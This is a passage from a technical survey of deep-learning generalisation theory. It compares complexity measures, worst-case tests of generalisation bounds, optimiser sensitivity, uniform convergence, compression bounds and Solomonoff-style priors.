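| Quantity | Kendall's $\tau$ | Granulated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.26 | −0.34 |
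| VC-dimension bound | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The path norm adds up the squared product of the weights along every path from an input to an output. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10%.

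The spectral-norm bound ranked networks in roughly the wrong order. Deeper networks generalised better but had larger bounds, and dropout appeared to increase the norms while it reduced the generalisation gap. The distance from initialisation also ranked the networks badly, even among those trained without weight decay. This counts against theories in which staying close to the starting weights explains generalisation. The most successful quantity, sharpness relative to the size of the weights, is only part of a bound.

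A hyperparameter can make a quantity and the generalisation gap move together, as the learning rate can with fractal dimension. Jiang and colleagues therefore also measured how much information a quantity's ranking gives about the gap once the values of up to two hyperparameters are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, sharpness scored 0.054, and the true gap with 2 points of noise scored 0.164. The study covered only small convolutional networks trained on two image datasets without data augmentation.

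### Worst cases and averages

Dziugaite and colleagues object to averaging because a quantity can do well on average and still be wrong every time for one kind of change. They tested 24 of these quantities on about 1.6 million pairs of networks. The two settings in each comparison differed only in learning rate, width, depth, training set size or dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN, photographs of house numbers). They trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting, giving 100 pairs per comparison, and counted how often the quantity predicted the larger gap for the wrong network. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in gap was too small to distinguish from noise, which left 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width.

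For every one of the 24 quantities, there was at least one comparison in which it was wrong on all the pairs. The failures were not evenly spread:

- Most quantities correctly predicted the effect of more training data, but some bounds that use Frobenius norms grew with the sample for small, shallow networks.
- Most quantities failed in most comparisons of depth. One PAC-Bayes quantity did well when the depth went from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5.
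- Norm-based quantities did better than the others when the learning rate changed.

The worst-case score is severe because a single bad comparison gives a quantity the lowest possible mark. Dziugaite and colleagues defend it by arguing that a theory is only as strong as its weakest prediction, and they also report averages and 90th percentiles. Valle-Pérez and Louis reply that the right standard depends on the use. For example, someone deciding how much data to collect needs a bound with the right dependence on sample size, but may not care about its dependence on depth.

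Dziugaite and colleagues also explain why a valid bound can fail such a test. The bound for a maximum-margin linear classifier grows with the length of its weight vector. Shrinking the vector after training lowers the value the formula gives but does not change the classifier's predictions or test error. The length is informative only because training fixed the scale of the margins. A norm can therefore predict generalisation under one training procedure without causing it, and can stop predicting it when the procedure changes.

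### Small changes to the training settings

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, looked for changes in training that barely affect the test error but greatly affect the proposed measures. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. With SGD, the path norm started at about $10^5$ and fell steadily as the sample grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated irregularly around $10^{-1}$. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was similar in all three cases.

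Linear regression suggests why changing the optimiser or learning rate could change how a deep network's norms depend on the sample size. Suppose we choose the exact fit with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm, which is the $p$-th root of the sum of the absolute weights, each raised to the power $p$. As the sample grows, the sum of absolute weights keeps changing in one direction if $p=2$ but levels off if $p=1.2$. Changing the optimiser or learning rate may similarly change which fits training tends to produce in a deep network.

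One PAC-Bayes measure was much less sensitive to the training settings, but it gave almost the same value on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though their test errors were very different. The marginal-likelihood bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis ranked the three datasets correctly. The experiments computed this bound with a Gaussian process, which approximates a very wide network. The calculation leaves out the optimiser, which partly explains why the bound is stable when the training settings change.

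Optimisers select different functions, and a good measure should react to them. This could justify the unstable measures, but Zhang and Louis accept the argument only where the predictions change. They use networks with normalisation layers, in which rescaling the weights does not change the output. They prove that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same function at every step as training with a suitably increasing learning rate and a changing weight decay. The weights can be far larger in the second run, so measures that depend on the size of the weights can differ greatly between two identical predictors.

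### Whether uniform convergence is the wrong tool

Nagarajan and Kolter concluded that the problem may lie in uniform convergence itself, based on the growth of norm bounds and on their counterexamples. In the tasks they constructed, even complete knowledge of the algorithm does not give a useful two-sided bound. Mikhail Belkin went further in a 2019 talk, saying that for models that fit their data exactly, uniform bounds with tight enough constants did not exist and that there was "no reason they should exist".

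Zhou and colleagues answered this for linear regression by restricting uniform convergence to low-norm models with zero training error, and obtained the right constant. Negrea and colleagues kept the two-sided bound but applied it to a surrogate for the trained model.

Both replies show that the counterexamples rule out a particular use of uniform convergence, but neither shows that uniform convergence explains why deep networks generalise. Zhou and colleagues' proof covers only linear models with Gaussian inputs, and Negrea and colleagues still needed a separate calculation for the effect of fitted noise. Nagarajan and Kolter's conclusion is similarly limited, since they proved it only for artificial tasks.

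### Preferences for simple models

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that the main facts about how deep networks generalise need no new theory. Its central idea is a soft inductive bias, a preference for some models over others that rules out none of them. An example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty of $\gamma^j w_j^2$ on the coefficient $w_j$ of $x^j$. With $\gamma=2$, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty on $x$ and 1,024 on $x^{10}$. If the data lie on a line, the exact fit with the smallest penalty is that line. If the data are noise, the polynomial uses its higher powers to fit them too. It can therefore memorise noise and still generalise on structured data, as deep networks do.

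The description-length bound turns this preference into a guarantee, because a shorter code means a smaller penalty. It also distinguishes real labels from random ones. There are $10^{50{,}000}$ ways to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so a network that fits random labels almost always takes at least about 166,000 bits to describe. The penalty is then about 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous. For the true labels, Lotfi and colleagues' 2022 method bounded the test error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%. Wilson concludes that PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds already supply the measure of simplicity that the random-label experiment seemed to require.

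Wilson also doubts that the details of SGD matter much, and cites experiments in which full-batch gradient descent did nearly as well. In another experiment, researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with a low training loss, and that network generalised competitively. This method is practical only for small training samples, because random weights almost never fit a large one. But if the result extends to larger samples, the architecture's inductive bias explains more of the generalisation than the choice of training algorithm does.

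Zhang and Louis question whether the tight compression bounds explain the original network. In their tests of the 2022 method, the quantised network's training error was large and grew towards its test error as the sample grew. The complexity term hardly changed with the sample size and was similar for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They argue that the bound therefore mostly measures how well the compression worked. A nearly constant complexity term is not a fault in itself, since the bound divides it by $n$. The large training error is a more serious problem, because the original networks, whose success needs explaining, fit their training data almost perfectly.

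Wilson's account also depends on the empirical claim that networks tend to find models that are both accurate and compressible on real data. Wilson cites evidence that larger networks are more strongly biased towards simple models, but calls the reason an open question.

### Why the training error is low

A bound on the generalisation gap does not explain why a network can reach a low training error with a model simple enough for the bound to apply. Ebtekar and colleagues argued in September 2026 that statistical learning theory cannot explain this. A small set of hypotheses prevents overfitting but may contain no good model for the problem. A very large set, with preferences among its hypotheses, always contains a good model, but the guarantee for that model is weak unless the preferences happen to suit the problem.

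They illustrate this with functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to themselves, using arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by 19. We observe that $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. Two candidates fit:

$$f_1(x)=x,\qquad f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11).$$

The functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ predict 0 and 9 for $f(0)$. Most people prefer $f_1$ because it belongs to the small set of functions $a_1x+a_0$, which has $19^2=361$ members. But $f_2$ belongs to the set $x^3-4x^2+a_1x+a_0$, which also has 361 members. A bound that counts hypotheses gives the same guarantee for either set, provided the set is fixed before seeing the data. The bound does not determine which set to fix. $19^{16}$ functions agree with the three observations, and each possible value of $f(0)$ occurs in exactly one nineteenth of them.

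Experience with earlier problems does not remove the difficulty, because learning which preferences work is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to the next problem in the series. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore look for a preference they can justify without past data. They start from Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a mixture of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. In their version, the programs can use all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can do better only to the extent that its code contains information about the data. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, so they offer it as an ideal that modern AI systems may roughly approximate.

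Wilson's position is close to this, since the description-length bound can use the same preference for short programs. The bound is valid under any prior, so Wilson can treat the simple structure of real data as a fact about the world without explaining it. Ebtekar and colleagues object that "simple" has no fixed meaning, because every probability distribution corresponds to some code that gives its most likely outcomes the shortest descriptions. Sterkenburg and other critics dispute whether Solomonoff induction is the right standard. Even if it is, the theorem does not show that a particular network trained with SGD comes close to it.

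### New data from the same distribution

These bounds apply only to fresh data from the distribution that produced the training sample. Suppose 2% of that distribution is photographs of night scenes, and a classifier gets all of them wrong and everything else right. Its test error is 2%, so a bound of 2% would be perfectly tight, but its error rises to 50% if night scenes make up half of the photographs it receives in use. The bounds also do not cover inputs constructed to cause mistakes, such as the training examples with negated noise that Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier got wrong.

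An ordinary test set has the same limitation, but we can collect a new one wherever we intend to use the model and repeat the binomial calculation. A bound that uses only the original training sample gives no guarantee in the new setting unless we assume something about how the two distributions are related.
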